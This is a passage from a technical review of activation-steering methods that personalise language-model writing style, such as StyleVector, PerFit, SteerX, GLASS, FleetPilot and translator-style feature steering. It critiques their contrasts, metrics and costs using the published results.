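The exact ratio depends on how one counts. An adapter of width 8 that modifies two weight tables in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, a common choice, has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up 17 MB at four bytes per number. The vector has 4,096 numbers, so the adapter would be about 1,000 times as large. The rest of the 1,700-fold difference would come from rounding or from storing the vector at lower precision. The vector saves less space compared with retrieval, which stores the user's past texts and needed between 0.10 and 0.83 MB per user.

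Retrieval took the least time to set up, about a second or less per user, compared with 12 to 27 seconds for StyleVector and one to two minutes for an adapter. Its time per request depended on how much the user had written. Retrieval was faster than StyleVector on reviews (8.2 seconds against 11.8) and scholarly titles (9.5 against 10.5), but slower on abstracts (18.9 against 15.6) and headlines (12.5 against 10.3), where users had longer histories to search. The adapters were slowest on all four tasks because the system had to load each one and merge it into the model.

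### One user's style, or human writing in general?

StyleVector contrasts text written by the user with text written by GPT-3.5. The difference therefore reflects both how this user differs from other people and how people differ from GPT-3.5. A vector that captured only the second could still raise the scores. The reference texts are all written by people, so moving the output towards human writing in general should increase word overlap for every user.

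Zhang and colleagues offer a probing experiment as evidence that the model encodes individual style. For each user and layer, they trained a classifier to separate the user's real texts from GPT-3.5's neutral answers to the same requests. The average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. But the test included no texts by other people, so a classifier that recognised only GPT-3.5's style would do just as well.

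The difference between human and machine writing is also large. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had two models imitate bloggers and measured similarity with LUAR, a network trained to judge whether two texts have the same author. In the main test, with 50 bloggers, the average similarity was 0.756 between texts by the same blogger, 0.626 between texts by different bloggers, and at most 0.508 between the imitations and the bloggers they imitated. The imitations were therefore less similar to their targets than other bloggers' texts were, on average. Sawant personalised the text through prompts and did not test steering, so the result doesn't show what StyleVector's vectors contain. It does suggest that subtracting machine text from a user's text will mostly capture the difference between human and machine writing, unless individual differences stand out more in the activations than in LUAR.

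StyleVector's gains weakly support the same conclusion. They were largest on tweets, where users had the shortest histories (about 18 texts each), and very small on headlines, where users had the longest (287). Braun found that steering directions typically needed about 150 examples to stabilize, so a vector that works well after 18 may reflect something large and easy to estimate, such as how tweets differ from a chatbot's paraphrases. The evidence is weak because the tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

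In the rewriting test with user_310, however, GPT wrote both halves of the contrast and the vector still moved the output towards the chosen habit, so at least in that example the method picked up something other than the difference between humans and machines. The researchers also found that users' vectors formed clusters. Users in one cluster liked to start headlines with a number and end them with a label such as "(PHOTOS)", on subjects ranging from American football to opera. That looks like a real shared habit, although a method that reads only the last token may be especially sensitive to a closing bracket. The researchers describe users in a second cluster as fond of dashes, but all six headlines they print from it are about American politics, so the method may have grouped these users by subject.

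Replacing GPT-3.5 with other models made little difference to the results. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the replacements were machines too. *FleetPilot* (2026), a later personalisation method, similarly cautions that the linear approximation behind steering does not show that a contrast isolates what a user prefers.

Swapping the vectors would settle whether the gain is personal. An experiment would steer the same requests with the user's own vector, another user's vector from the same task, the average of all users' vectors, and no vector, keeping the vectors at equal length. If a stranger's vector or the average worked as well as the user's own, the gain would come from something users share. The advantage of the user's own vector over the average would measure the personal part. The probe needs a similar change, with other people's texts in place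 of the neutral ones. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested personal vectors in a different setting, conversation, and found that a person's own vector beat a stranger's but only tied with no vector.

Another remedy is to contrast users with each other from the start. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request preceded by examples from the user's own history with a request preceded by examples from other users' histories. People wrote both sets of examples, so the differences between human and machine writing should largely cancel out. However, a search program picks the user's own examples for their relevance to the request, while the other users' examples are random, so the vector may also encode being on topic.

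### The shift that users have in common

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, compared many users' vectors to see how much they shared. Their method of computing each vector differs from StyleVector's. They ran each user's requests through Llama 2 7B twice, once alone and once preceded by the most relevant items from the user's history, and averaged the difference between the two runs' layer 16 activations at the request's last token. They preferred this token because its activation influences the answer from the first word, whereas StyleVector reads the activation after the answer has ended. They also doubted that GPT-3.5's answers are a reliable neutral baseline for other models.

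Liu and colleagues then used singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find the few directions that account for most of the vectors' content. Along the first direction, nearly all users' vectors had shifted the same way by a similar amount, which they call a collective shift. Along the next four, the average shift was close to zero but users varied widely, and they call these personalised shifts.

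Replacing the user's history with random text of the same length moved the vectors much less, so longer prompts were not the main cause of the shift. But again there was no control using a different user's history, which might have produced the same shift. The shared direction also differed between tasks, though it was similar for headlines and scholarly titles, so it may largely represent having examples of the task in the prompt.

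Some of the variation between users has little to do with style. For scholarly titles, the ten users furthest from the shared shift had requests with no usable abstract. Several had only a note saying that an abstract was not available.

Liu and colleagues turned these observations into a training method, also called PerFit. It learns a small correction to the activations in two stages, first from many users together and then from each user separately. Each stage changes an activation x as follows:

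x' = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

Here R reduces the activation's 4,096 numbers to between 4 and 32, W and b determine their target values, and Rᵀ converts the correction back to full size. Unlike a style vector, the correction depends on x, so it varies from token to token. In the tests, the two stages together used on average 92.3% fewer trained parameters than OPPU, which trains a shared LoRA adapter and then a personal one.

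Comparing the first stage with the full method shows roughly how much the personal part adds. In news categorisation and movie tagging, the model has to choose the label the user would choose.

| Task and measure | Shared stage only | Personal stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.169 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-L | 0.450 | 0.438 | 0.472 |
| News categorisation, accuracy | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.818 |
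| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.466 | 0.620 | 0.630 |

Without any personalisation, Llama 2 scored 0.029 on headlines and 0.123 on tweets, so the shared stage alone achieved about nine-tenths of the total improvement on both writing tasks. The choice of users for that stage made little difference. When the researchers used data from five different groups of users, the final tweet scores for a fixed set of new users stayed between 0.433 and 0.446.

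The starting model had no chat training, so much of what it learned in the shared stage was probably what a headline or a tweet should look like. The results therefore don't show that a tenth of writing style is personal. Training on one user's history alone did about as well on headlines as training on everyone else's, because the model can also learn the task from a single history. The personal stage mattered far more for movie tags, where it raised accuracy from 0.466 to 0.630. How a person labels films may be more individual, or easier to measure, than how they word a headline.

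PerFit's collective shift shows that vectors computed separately for each user can have a large part in common, and that this part can account for most of an improvement in word overlap. The shift differs from StyleVector's gap between human and machine, because PerFit's contrast contains no machine-written answers. When Liu and colleagues ran StyleVector themselves, it raised the tweet score only from 0.123 to 0.127.

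### What word overlap can show

The headlines for user_310 show how ROUGE-L can miss a stylistic habit. The real headline, "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe", has ten words. StyleVector's headline also has ten, of which two ("tips" and "for") match in order, so it scores 0.20. The version computed after GPT had removed the user's colons produced "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online", which has eight words and matches three ("tips", "to" and "safe"), so it scores 0.33. This headline scores higher despite lacking the colon, the user's most typical habit, because ROUGE-L as usually computed ignores punctuation.

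Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, measured how often such errors occur. In one test, they used each metric to compare a reference text with two candidates from the same genre, one by the same author and one by someone else. ROUGE-L identified the same author's text 67.3% of the time and METEOR 65.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Another test was closer to StyleVector's evaluation. A model answered the same request with and without a sample of the author's writing, and the researchers used each metric to identify the personalised answer by comparing both with the author's real text. ROUGE-L was correct 63.1% of the time and METEOR 54.7%.

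The second test assumes that the writing sample brought the answer closer to the author's style, which may not always be true. Even GPT-4.1 as a judge reached only 67.8%, and its lead over ROUGE-L could be due to chance. Combining several metrics worked better than using any single one.

Small errors matter less in an average over thousands of users, so a consistent rise in ROUGE-L shows that the outputs moved towards the reference texts. Shorter answers, a more suitable format, better coverage of the content and a closer match to the user's style can all raise the score, so the rise alone doesn't show which of them caused it. Gains on titles and tweets are especially hard to attribute to the user's style, because a chat model that adds a polite introduction to a nine-word title loses much of its score for reasons unrelated to the user.

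*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) combines four more direct measures: a model that guesses the author of a text, one that judges whether two texts have the same author, a measure of stylistic distance and a detector of AI-generated text. The detector would be particularly useful here because it could reveal a vector that makes text more human without making it more like the user's. Such measures can disagree. In Sawant's data, scores from LUAR, an LLM judge and a count of common function words were almost uncorrelated, and the judge found more of the author's typical traits in some imitations than in the author's own posts.

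### Several habits in one vector

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple subtraction may not fully separate style from content, and that a single vector mixes word choice, sentence structure and the organisation of a text. Adjusting α strengthens or weakens all of these together, so a user could not use it to keep the colons but lose the "Tips for". *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a user's history contains standard phrases that anyone would use, and that averaging over all of it dilutes what is specific to the user.

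Habits in the same vector can also work against each other. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* computes separate vectors for aspects of an author's style, such as tone, syntax and structure. These vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, but once the researchers removed the strongest common direction, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Averaging the vectors therefore cancels some of what distinguishes the aspects. The researchers interpret the common direction as the core of the author's style, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect the language model that wrote their contrast texts, a doubt that also applies to StyleVector.

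People write differently in different settings. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) gives the example of formal emails and casual forum posts, and computes an additional vector for each group of similar requests. If a user writes long, careful emails and short, careless posts, an average over both could describe a style the user never uses. StyleVector's tests could not reveal this problem because each task contains only one kind of text from each user.

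## Vectors chosen to fit each request

StyleVector gives each user a single vector, averaged over their whole history, and adds it whatever the request. This could work badly even for someone who writes only headlines, because an average over different kinds of article may suit none of them. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two headlines by one user in the news data to show how much one person's writing varies. The user wrote "I Still Stumble Over The Question, How Many Children Do You Have?" for a personal essay and "After The Earthquake In Mexico, Everyone Was A Hero" for a piece about a photo project.

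Users' histories also go out of date. *WASP* (2026) measured how well a language model predicted users' later texts when given different parts of their histories, using cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns the real words a higher probability. For Amazon reviews, cross-entropy was 2.451 with the user's most recent texts, 2.497 with the oldest and 2.539 with another user's, so the oldest texts helped about half as much as the newest. For paper abstracts, the figures were 1.993, 2.054 and 2.058, so the oldest texts were hardly better than another user's.

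*SPRInG* (2026) found that users' abstracts and reviews changed more between the first and last of five periods than random variation within a user's history would explain, but cautions that not every such difference is a change of preference. A researcher who moves to a new subject would produce the same pattern without changing style.

Three recent methods aim to improve on a plain average. SteerX looks for the parts of a user's history that reflect their preferences, GLASS adds a second vector for the type of request, and FleetPilot assembles new vectors for every request.

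### Keeping the words that reflect a preference

Zhao and colleagues, who developed SteerX, ask which words in a past text are there because of who wrote it. They treat this as a question of causal inference. The effect of the user is the difference between the real text and what a person without individual preferences would have written in the same situation. Nobody can observe that second text, so SteerX estimates the effect with a language model. For each token in a past text, it computes

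Δ = log p(token | request, rest of the user's history) − log p(token | request)

and keeps the token if Δ reaches a threshold τ. Suppose the model gives the word "gem" a probability of 0.5% from the request alone, and 2% after it has also read the user's other reviews. With natural logarithms, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. If "the" has a probability of 30% both times, its Δ is 0. The researchers set τ to 1.0 for film reviews and 0.7 for Reddit posts, so a token had to become about 2.7 or 2 times as likely.

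The weak point is the comparison with an empty history. Reading any user's film review makes words such as "film" and "stars" more likely, so some of the selected tokens may reflect the genre rather than the user. Comparing with another user's history instead would remove most of this effect. The estimate also used little data in the experiments, where the history was only the two past texts most similar to the request. When SteerX scored one of them, only the other would be left to represent the user.

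The selected tokens are fragments, so a language model turns them into a fluent description. One description notes that a user's reviews "often include quantifiable observations, such as star ratings". SteerX then adds the descriptions to StyleVector's contrast between the user's texts and neutral ones:

v = mean[γ(h_text − h_neutral) + (1 − γ)(h_description − h_neutral)]

The researchers used γ = 0.4 for reviews and 0.1 for posts, which gives the descriptions more weight than the user's own writing. This is an odd choice for capturing style, because a description of someone's sarcasm can be written without any sarcasm.

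The SteerX paper also applies its method to Context Steering, which changes the model's final word scores instead of its hidden activations. Context Steering scores each possible next word with and without the user's history and adds a multiple of the difference. SteerX computes that difference from the descriptions instead of the raw history.

The tests used the 100 most active users for each task and two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Every personalised method also had the two retrieved texts as context. The table gives METEOR scores.

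| Method | Reviews, 8B model | Reviews, 14B model | Posts, 8B model | Posts, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.1911 | 0.1884 | 0.1649 | 0.1952 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.2090 | 0.2184 | 0.1913 | 0.2221 |
| StyleVector | 0.2099 | 0.2199 | 0.1896 | 0.2148 |
| StyleVector with SteerX | 0.2140 | 0.2191 | 0.1940 | 0.2154 |
| Context Steering | 0.2168 | 0.2184 | 0.2086 | 0.2237 |
| Context Steering with SteerX | 0.2238 | 0.2243 | 0.2089 | 0.2329 |

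SteerX improved StyleVector in three of the four comparisons, by at most 0.0044, and Context Steering in all four, by up to 0.0092. Plain StyleVector added almost nothing to retrieval on reviews and lowered the scores on posts. Zhao and colleagues report average improvements over the unpersonalised model of up to 57.8%, but these come mostly from BLEU, which rose from 1.1 to 3.2 out of 100 in the 57.8% case.

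The selection step seems to help. On Reddit posts, steering with the selected tokens worked better than steering without selection, and turning those tokens into descriptions helped further. The selected tokens also worked better than words from LIWC, a fixed dictionary that psychologists use to link language to personal traits.

The researchers' main example, a steered review of the film *Marley and Me*, is less convincing because the request already contained the details they present as a match with the user's style. The request included a five-star rating and a review title warning readers not to let the previews fool them. The steered review calls the film "a five-star movie" and repeats the warning.

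### A general vector and one for each kind of request

GLASS, the method in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, combines a global vector for the user's overall style with a local one for each group of similar requests. To build the global vector, it runs the user's past texts through Llama 3 8B and passes each token's activation h through a sparse autoencoder, which turns it into about 131,000 feature strengths, z, most of them zero. GLASS averages z over all the tokens and converts the average back into an activation:

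z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

v_G = W_d mean(z) + b_d

Here W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d are the autoencoder's trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The formula gives little reason to expect that the autoencoder separates style from subject matter, although the researchers argue that it does. Converting back only multiplies by fixed weights and adds a constant, so converting the average gives the same result as converting every token and then averaging. The global vector is therefore the user's average activation, apart from whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. No step selects the features that represent style. The method also doesn't contrast the user's headlines with other people's, so the vector includes everything they have in common.

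The autoencoder improved results on scholarly titles. The global vector scored 0.4620 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of their order, compared with 0.4403 for an ordinary average of activations. Perhaps the part of the activations that the autoencoder loses had been lowering the score.

The local vectors do use a contrast:

1. Group the user's past requests by the words they contain.
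2. For a past request, try other texts from the same group as examples in the prompt, and keep those that bring the model's answer closest to the user's real one.
3. Run the request with these examples and the user's real answer, adding the global vector along the way. Average the activations over the answer to get h⁺.
4. Run the request with random examples from other users, let the model write its own answer, and average the activations over that to get h⁻.
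5. Average the differences within the group: v_C = mean(h⁺ − h⁻).

When a new request arrives, GLASS finds the nearest group and makes two additions at different layers:

h' = h + αv_G at layer 19

h' = h + βv_C at layer 23

h⁺ comes from human writing and h⁻ from the model's, so the local vector, like StyleVector's, may partly represent how human writing differs from the model's.

The researchers removed each vector in turn and measured ROUGE-1:

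| Vectors used | News headlines | Scholarly titles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1547 | 0.4433 |
| Local only | 0.1624 | 0.4447 |
| Global only | 0.1772 | 0.4670 |
| Both | 0.1872 | 0.4875 |

The global vector, which is the same for every request, accounts for more than half of the improvement on both tasks. The local vector improves results very little on its own but adds 0.0100 and 0.0205 when combined with the global vector.

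Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to the individual user. With one past headline instead of five, GLASS scored 0.1802, almost four-fifths of the way from the unpersonalised score to its score with five. One headline reveals few of a user's habits, but it does show what a headline looks like. In one of the paper's examples, the unsteered model writes a 22-word sentence about Facebook and Instagram removing posts, and GLASS shortens it to "Facebook and Instagram began removing posts about abortion". The user's real headline uses the present tense and capitalises every word, but the steered version does neither.

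### The same answer in two contexts

FleetPilot, a later version of Fints, comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. It runs the user's real answer to a past request through the model twice and changes only the text before it, whereas StyleVector compares two different answers. The prompt includes relevant texts from the user's own history, excluding that answer, in one run and random texts from other users in the other.

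FleetPilot measures the difference at two places in one layer. The first is u, the residual stream just after the attention part has added to it. The second is m, which the feedforward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes from u. The layer passes on u + m. Averaging over the tokens of the answer gives two vectors for each past request:

Δ_attn = mean(u after own history) − mean(u after others' history)

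Δ_MLP = mean(m after own history) − mean(m after others' history)

FleetPilot stores both with a search key computed from the request, the user's texts and the answer. For a new request, a search program finds the stored entries most similar to it. FleetPilot averages their vectors to get s_attn and s_MLP, and adds these in order:

u' = u + αs_attn

m' = MLP(u') + βs_MLP

layer output = u' + m'

The order matters because the MLP takes the changed u' as its input. For example, suppose a toy MLP subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with 0. If u = 0.5, the MLP outputs 0 and the layer passes on 0.5. If αs_attn = 1 and βs_MLP = 0.2 are added in order, u' = 1.5, the MLP outputs 0.5, m' = 0.7 and the layer passes on 2.2. Adding both vectors to the layer's finished output would give only 1.7.

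Because the answer is the same in both runs, its words can't cause the difference between them. As in Fints, however, the user's own texts are relevant to the request, while the other users' texts are random. Du and colleagues state formally that the contrast isolates the user's preferences only if the two contexts otherwise change the activations equally on average. They say that differences in topic, length and factual content could violate this condition. Picking the other users' texts by relevance too would remove much of this problem.

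Popp and colleagues argue for a different contrast, in which the negative examples have the style that the output needs to move away from. In their case, this was the model's own default style for the same content. Their approach makes sense if the aim is to stop a model from writing like a chatbot. Other people's writing is a better comparison for finding out what distinguishes one user from another, although a vector built that way may do less to counter the model's default.

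### What FleetPilot added to prompting

Du and colleagues tested FleetPilot on news headlines, paper abstracts and PersonalWAB, a task where the model must choose the web function a user needs and fill in its settings. Each dataset had 200 users, whose earlier texts served as history and later ones as tests. The adapters in the table are OPPU's, and the StyleVector scores are for the difference-of-means version.

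| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web functions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.1432 | 0.3503 | 0.6017 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.1665 | 0.3771 | 0.8330 |
| StyleVector | 0.1694 | 0.3790 | 0.8137 |
| Adapter for each user | 0.1779 | 0.3848 | 0.8394 |
| FleetPilot, attention vector only | 0.1752 | 0.3938 | 0.8588 |
| FleetPilot, both vectors | 0.1816 | 0.3990 | 0.8566 |

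FleetPilot keeps retrieved text in the prompt, and the competing methods also had examples there, so the table shows what steering adds to prompting. Prompting with five examples and no steering achieves about 60% of FleetPilot's total improvement on headlines and 90% on web functions. The researchers did not test the vectors without the retrieved text, so it is unclear whether the vectors could replace it. Keeping the text also makes prompts longer and repeatedly exposes personal records to the company running the model, two drawbacks the researchers criticise in prompting.

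FleetPilot beat the adapters on headlines by only 0.0037, but it required no training. Using vectors at both places helped on the two writing tasks. On web functions, the attention vector alone did slightly better, so using both isn't always worth the extra complexity.

StyleVector's results are much weaker here than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. With five examples already given, it raised the score by 0.0029 for headlines and 0.0019 for abstracts, and it lowered accuracy on web functions. Zhang and colleagues had preferred to compute the vector as a difference of means, but logistic regression worked better on all three tasks, scoring 0.1712 on headlines, 0.3831 on abstracts and 0.8436 on web functions. The weaker results may be partly due to the examples, which had already shown the model what a headline or an abstract looks like and left less for the vector to add.

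### Later periods, short histories and running costs

To test for changing tastes, Du and colleagues divided the headlines into three time ranges and gave each method only earlier texts. FleetPilot had the best ROUGE-1 score in every range:

| Method | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.1620 | 0.1291 | 0.1491 |
| Adapter for each user | 0.1751 | 0.1496 | 0.1560 |
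| StyleVector | 0.1556 | 0.1508 | 0.1602 |
| FleetPilot | 0.1787 | 0.1531 | 0.1782 |

FleetPilot outperformed all the other methods on eight of the nine scores the researchers report. They say it did so in every range, but in the third range an older steering method called representation engineering had a higher ROUGE-L score, 0.1474 against FleetPilot's 0.1424.

FleetPilot's lead over StyleVector, which uses a fixed vector, was 0.0231, then 0.0023, then 0.0180 as time passed. That lead should tend to grow if FleetPilot does better by keeping up with changing tastes, so the results don't show that this is the reason. FleetPilot also selects past texts by similarity, with no preference for recent ones. The system in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) addresses change more directly. It keeps a steering direction and a strength for each user and category of preference, and updates both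 as the user gives feedback.

FleetPilot performed well with little user history. On abstracts, with 5% of each user's texts (about six on average), it scored 0.3920 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.3827 for StyleVector and 0.3764 for the adapters. Using half the history, about 59 texts, raised its score only to 0.3974. FleetPilot had the highest ROUGE-1 score at every history size tested, but a steering method designed for character traits always scored higher on ROUGE-L.

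Du and colleagues take these results as evidence that FleetPilot uses data efficiently. The results also raise a doubt about its central idea, because six past texts leave little to choose from, so careful selection can't explain much of the score. Having ten times as many texts raised the score by only 0.0054.

FleetPilot needs little extra time or storage. It increased the total time for 200 requests by 6% to 16%: from 63 to 72 seconds for headlines, from 670 to 712 for abstracts and from 1,162 to 1,344 for web functions. Searching for vectors took most of the extra time. Each vector takes about 10 KB, and the system keeps fewer than 100 per user, so the total is under 1 MB, compared with 18 MB for an adapter. However, StyleVector needs only one such vector per user, and FleetPilot must also store the past texts that it puts in the prompt. Adding a new text to a user's history requires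 computing new vectors but no training.

### Evidence on choosing vectors by request

The most direct test of choosing vectors by request is in the earlier paper on Fints, where Du and colleagues compared a plain average of stored vectors with one that depends on the request. The request-dependent average did slightly better, raising ROUGE-1 from 0.1737 to 0.1768 for headlines and from 0.3946 to 0.3982 for abstracts, and accuracy on web functions from 0.8458 to 0.8544. Adding vectors at two places raised the headline score further, to 0.1816.

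That final score and the ROUGE scores for abstracts are the same as FleetPilot's, although the Fints paper describes reading the activation at the end of the text and the FleetPilot paper describes averaging over the whole answer. We therefore can't tell from the published scores whether this change helped.

Adding vectors in two places also lost its advantage in another Fints test, which grouped headlines into three clusters and tested on each separately. A single vector for the whole layer scored 0.1762, 0.2047 and 0.1766, while the two-part version scored 0.1700, 0.1847 and 0.1639. In the second cluster, the two-part version also did worse than putting examples in the prompt, which scored 0.1965.

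*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* offers a more independent comparison, because its researchers had developed neither StyleVector nor Fints. On ROUGE-1, the fixed vector won on three tasks out of four:

| Task | StyleVector | Fints | GLASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.1727 | 0.1677 | 0.1872 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.4510 | 0.4452 | 0.4875 |
| Product reviews | 0.1773 | 0.2034 | 0.1742 |
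| Reddit posts | 0.1272 | 0.1118 | 0.1284 |

When GPT-5 rated how well the outputs matched each user, StyleVector and Fints each scored highest on two tasks. GLASS had the highest average across all four, but these ratings were only about 2 out of 5. The setup may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Adding random examples from the user's history to the prompt lowered the score for titles from 0.4433 to 0.1618, which suggests that the model handled prompts with examples badly.

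These comparisons give only weak support for choosing a vector for each request. The gain was small when the researchers changed only how the vector was chosen, and the fixed vector usually did better in an outside test.

The steering strength, α, can also vary by request. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* tested this for a different task, rewriting a text in another author's style. With a fixed strength, the style score peaked at about α = 0.5, and beyond that the output quickly lost the meaning of the original. The adaptive method increases α for each text until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowers it. Among the usable strengths, it favours high ones but penalises those that push the model's word probabilities too far from normal.

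This search scored 0.48 on style, equal to the best fixed strength, and preserved more of the meaning. It uses the strongest setting possible without damaging the text too much, on the assumption that this setting is best, and doesn't measure style directly. It also has to generate several trial versions of every text.

The same study compared StyleVector's single vector with its own full method, which combines vectors for several aspects of style and adjusts the strength. On Reddit texts, the full method raised one measure of style similarity from 0.552 to 0.676 with Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.655 to 0.678 with Qwen3-4B. How much worse a single fixed vector performs therefore depends heavily on the model.

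## Translators' styles, and steering compared with prompting

Two people who translate the same novel write about the same content, so differences between their versions are better evidence of style than differences between two users' headlines. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025; final version at EACL 2026) used such novels to test whether a model can imitate a particular translator from a few examples. It compared several kinds of steering with several kinds of prompt, which few studies so far have done.

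### Two translations of the same paragraph

The texts come from PAR3, a collection of novels divided into paragraphs, each with English versions by two professional literary translators. The researchers chose novels in German, Russian, Chinese, Italian, Dutch, French and Japanese. In an Italian passage about seawater, one translator wrote "The sea plays funny tricks" and the other wrote "The sea makes extraordinary changes". Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, translated the phrase too literally as "The sea makes of these jokes".

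To check that the styles were distinguishable, the researchers trained classifiers to label a paragraph as the work of the first translator, the second translator or a machine. Average accuracy was 86%, ranging from 77% for Japanese to 99% for Chinese. Two annotators given the simpler task of labelling 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* as human or machine translation were right only about 60% of the time, so a high classifier score doesn't mean that a reader would recognise the translator.

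The researchers next looked for style in the activations. They gave the model prompts containing 20 example translations, written either by a human translator or by the model itself. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the coming translation would count as human or machine. Accuracy peaked at about 95% in the middle layers, so the information is present before the model starts translating. But the test used only cases where the examples had succeeded in changing the style, so a probe could do well by detecting which kind of examples the prompt contained. Separating human from machine translation is also easier than separating one translator from another.

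### From an averaged vector to selected features

Scalena and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The first just asked for a translation. The second added a description of the translator's style, which GPT-4o had written after comparing 20 of the translator's paragraphs with other versions. The third included 20 of the translator's paragraphs as examples.

For steering, they computed an ordinary averaged vector from 20 examples and added it with α = 2. They also tested ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which trains a small correction to the activations. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out the features that distinguish the translator:

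1. Write two sets of prompts, one with examples by the target translator and one with examples for contrast, either machine translations or the other translator's work.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best, and convert it into feature strengths with the autoencoder.
3. Score each active feature by mutual information, which measures how much its strength reveals about which set a prompt came from. Keep the 40 highest-scoring features for the target style and for the contrast.
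4. Calculate the average strength of each of these features.
5. During translation, raise a target feature to its average whenever it is lower, and reduce a contrast feature to its average whenever it is higher. The steering strength α scales the resulting vector.

Suppose one feature represents old-fashioned dialogue and its average strength for the target translator is 4. With α = 1, the method adds 3 units of that feature if its current strength is 1, and nothing if its strength is already 5. An averaged vector would add the same amount in both cases. It would also include every other difference between the two sets of examples, whereas this method uses only the selected features.

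### Style, quality and cost

The table shows the classifier's probability for the target translator, followed by translation quality as measured by COMET. COMET is an automatic metric that here compares the output with the target translator's own version.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.70 |
| Description, contrasted with other translator | 0.20 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
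| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.73 |
| Averaged vector | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.70 |
| ReFT | 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 0.70 |
| Features, contrasted with machine | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.72 |
| Features, contrasted with other translator | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.72 |

On the two Gemma models, steering with features matched the translator's style slightly better than prompting with examples did, with almost no change in translation quality. On Llama the two were about equal, and both ReFT and the averaged vector did better on style. One possible reason is that the only public autoencoder for Llama covered layer 19, which may not have been the best layer to steer.

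StyleVector left open whether steering makes text personal or merely more human, and the classifier can also help answer that. A method that only made the output more human should divide the added probability about equally between the two translators. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with features contrasted with machine translation gave the two translators a combined probability of 0.46, of which 0.33, or 72%, went to the target. With examples in the prompt, the target's share was 65%, so both methods captured something of the individual translator's style. On Llama, the target's share with those features was only 53%, compared with 65% for the averaged vector and 72% for ReFT, so there the features seem mainly to have made the translation more human.

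The results depended heavily on the steering strength, α. In tests mostly on Gemma 2 2B, values up to 3 gave results close to those of the example prompt, and the researchers chose 5. Quality fell sharply from about 10. At values up to 150, the classifier classified nearly all the output as human in some languages, although much of it was incoherent.

Scalena and colleagues (2026) report in the final version of their paper that feature steering needs less computation during translation than prompting, probably because the model doesn't have to process 20 examples before each paragraph. If each example and its original together took 200 tokens, the examples would add 4,000 tokens. This saving doesn't account for training the autoencoder, which the researchers describe as resource-intensive. They used existing autoencoders, which limited them to models that already had one.

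### How steering can imitate a prompt

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether features and examples affect the model in the same way. They took the probe they had trained on prompts with examples and applied it to activations steered with features. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe detected human style in 94% of the cases where steering had changed the classifier's label from machine to human, but in only 7% of those where steering had failed. The figures for the 9B model were 93% and 12%.

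The researchers suggest that the two methods share a mechanism. Some resemblance is expected, because they chose the features by contrasting prompts with examples and trained the probe in much the same way. But that doesn't explain how the probe could distinguish successful steering from failed steering, so the finding is still some evidence for this. The finding is limited to what one probe can detect at one layer, and the activations may differ in other ways.

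Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, at least in one small part of the model. An attention head, one of several units in a layer's attention part, outputs a weighted average of values computed from the available tokens:

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value from token j and aⱼ is its weight. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, an extra prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, and the rest of the text has a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. The output is (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6)/8 = 3. Without the extra token, steering can produce the same output by changing the last token's weight to 4, the combined weight of the two tokens, and its value to 5, their weighted average. The output is then (4×1 + 4×5)/8 = 3.

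Zhu and Zhu proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a change to the activation can match a prompt's effect. The proof covers one attention head at a time and holds the rest of the text fixed. Longer prompts are generally harder to match, and there is no particular reason to expect an averaged vector to be the right change.

The idea led to experiments with brief steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and soon stops. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response, with less damage to the model's general abilities. Brief steering was competitive with prompting in balancing control and ability. It also affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning.

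### AxBench

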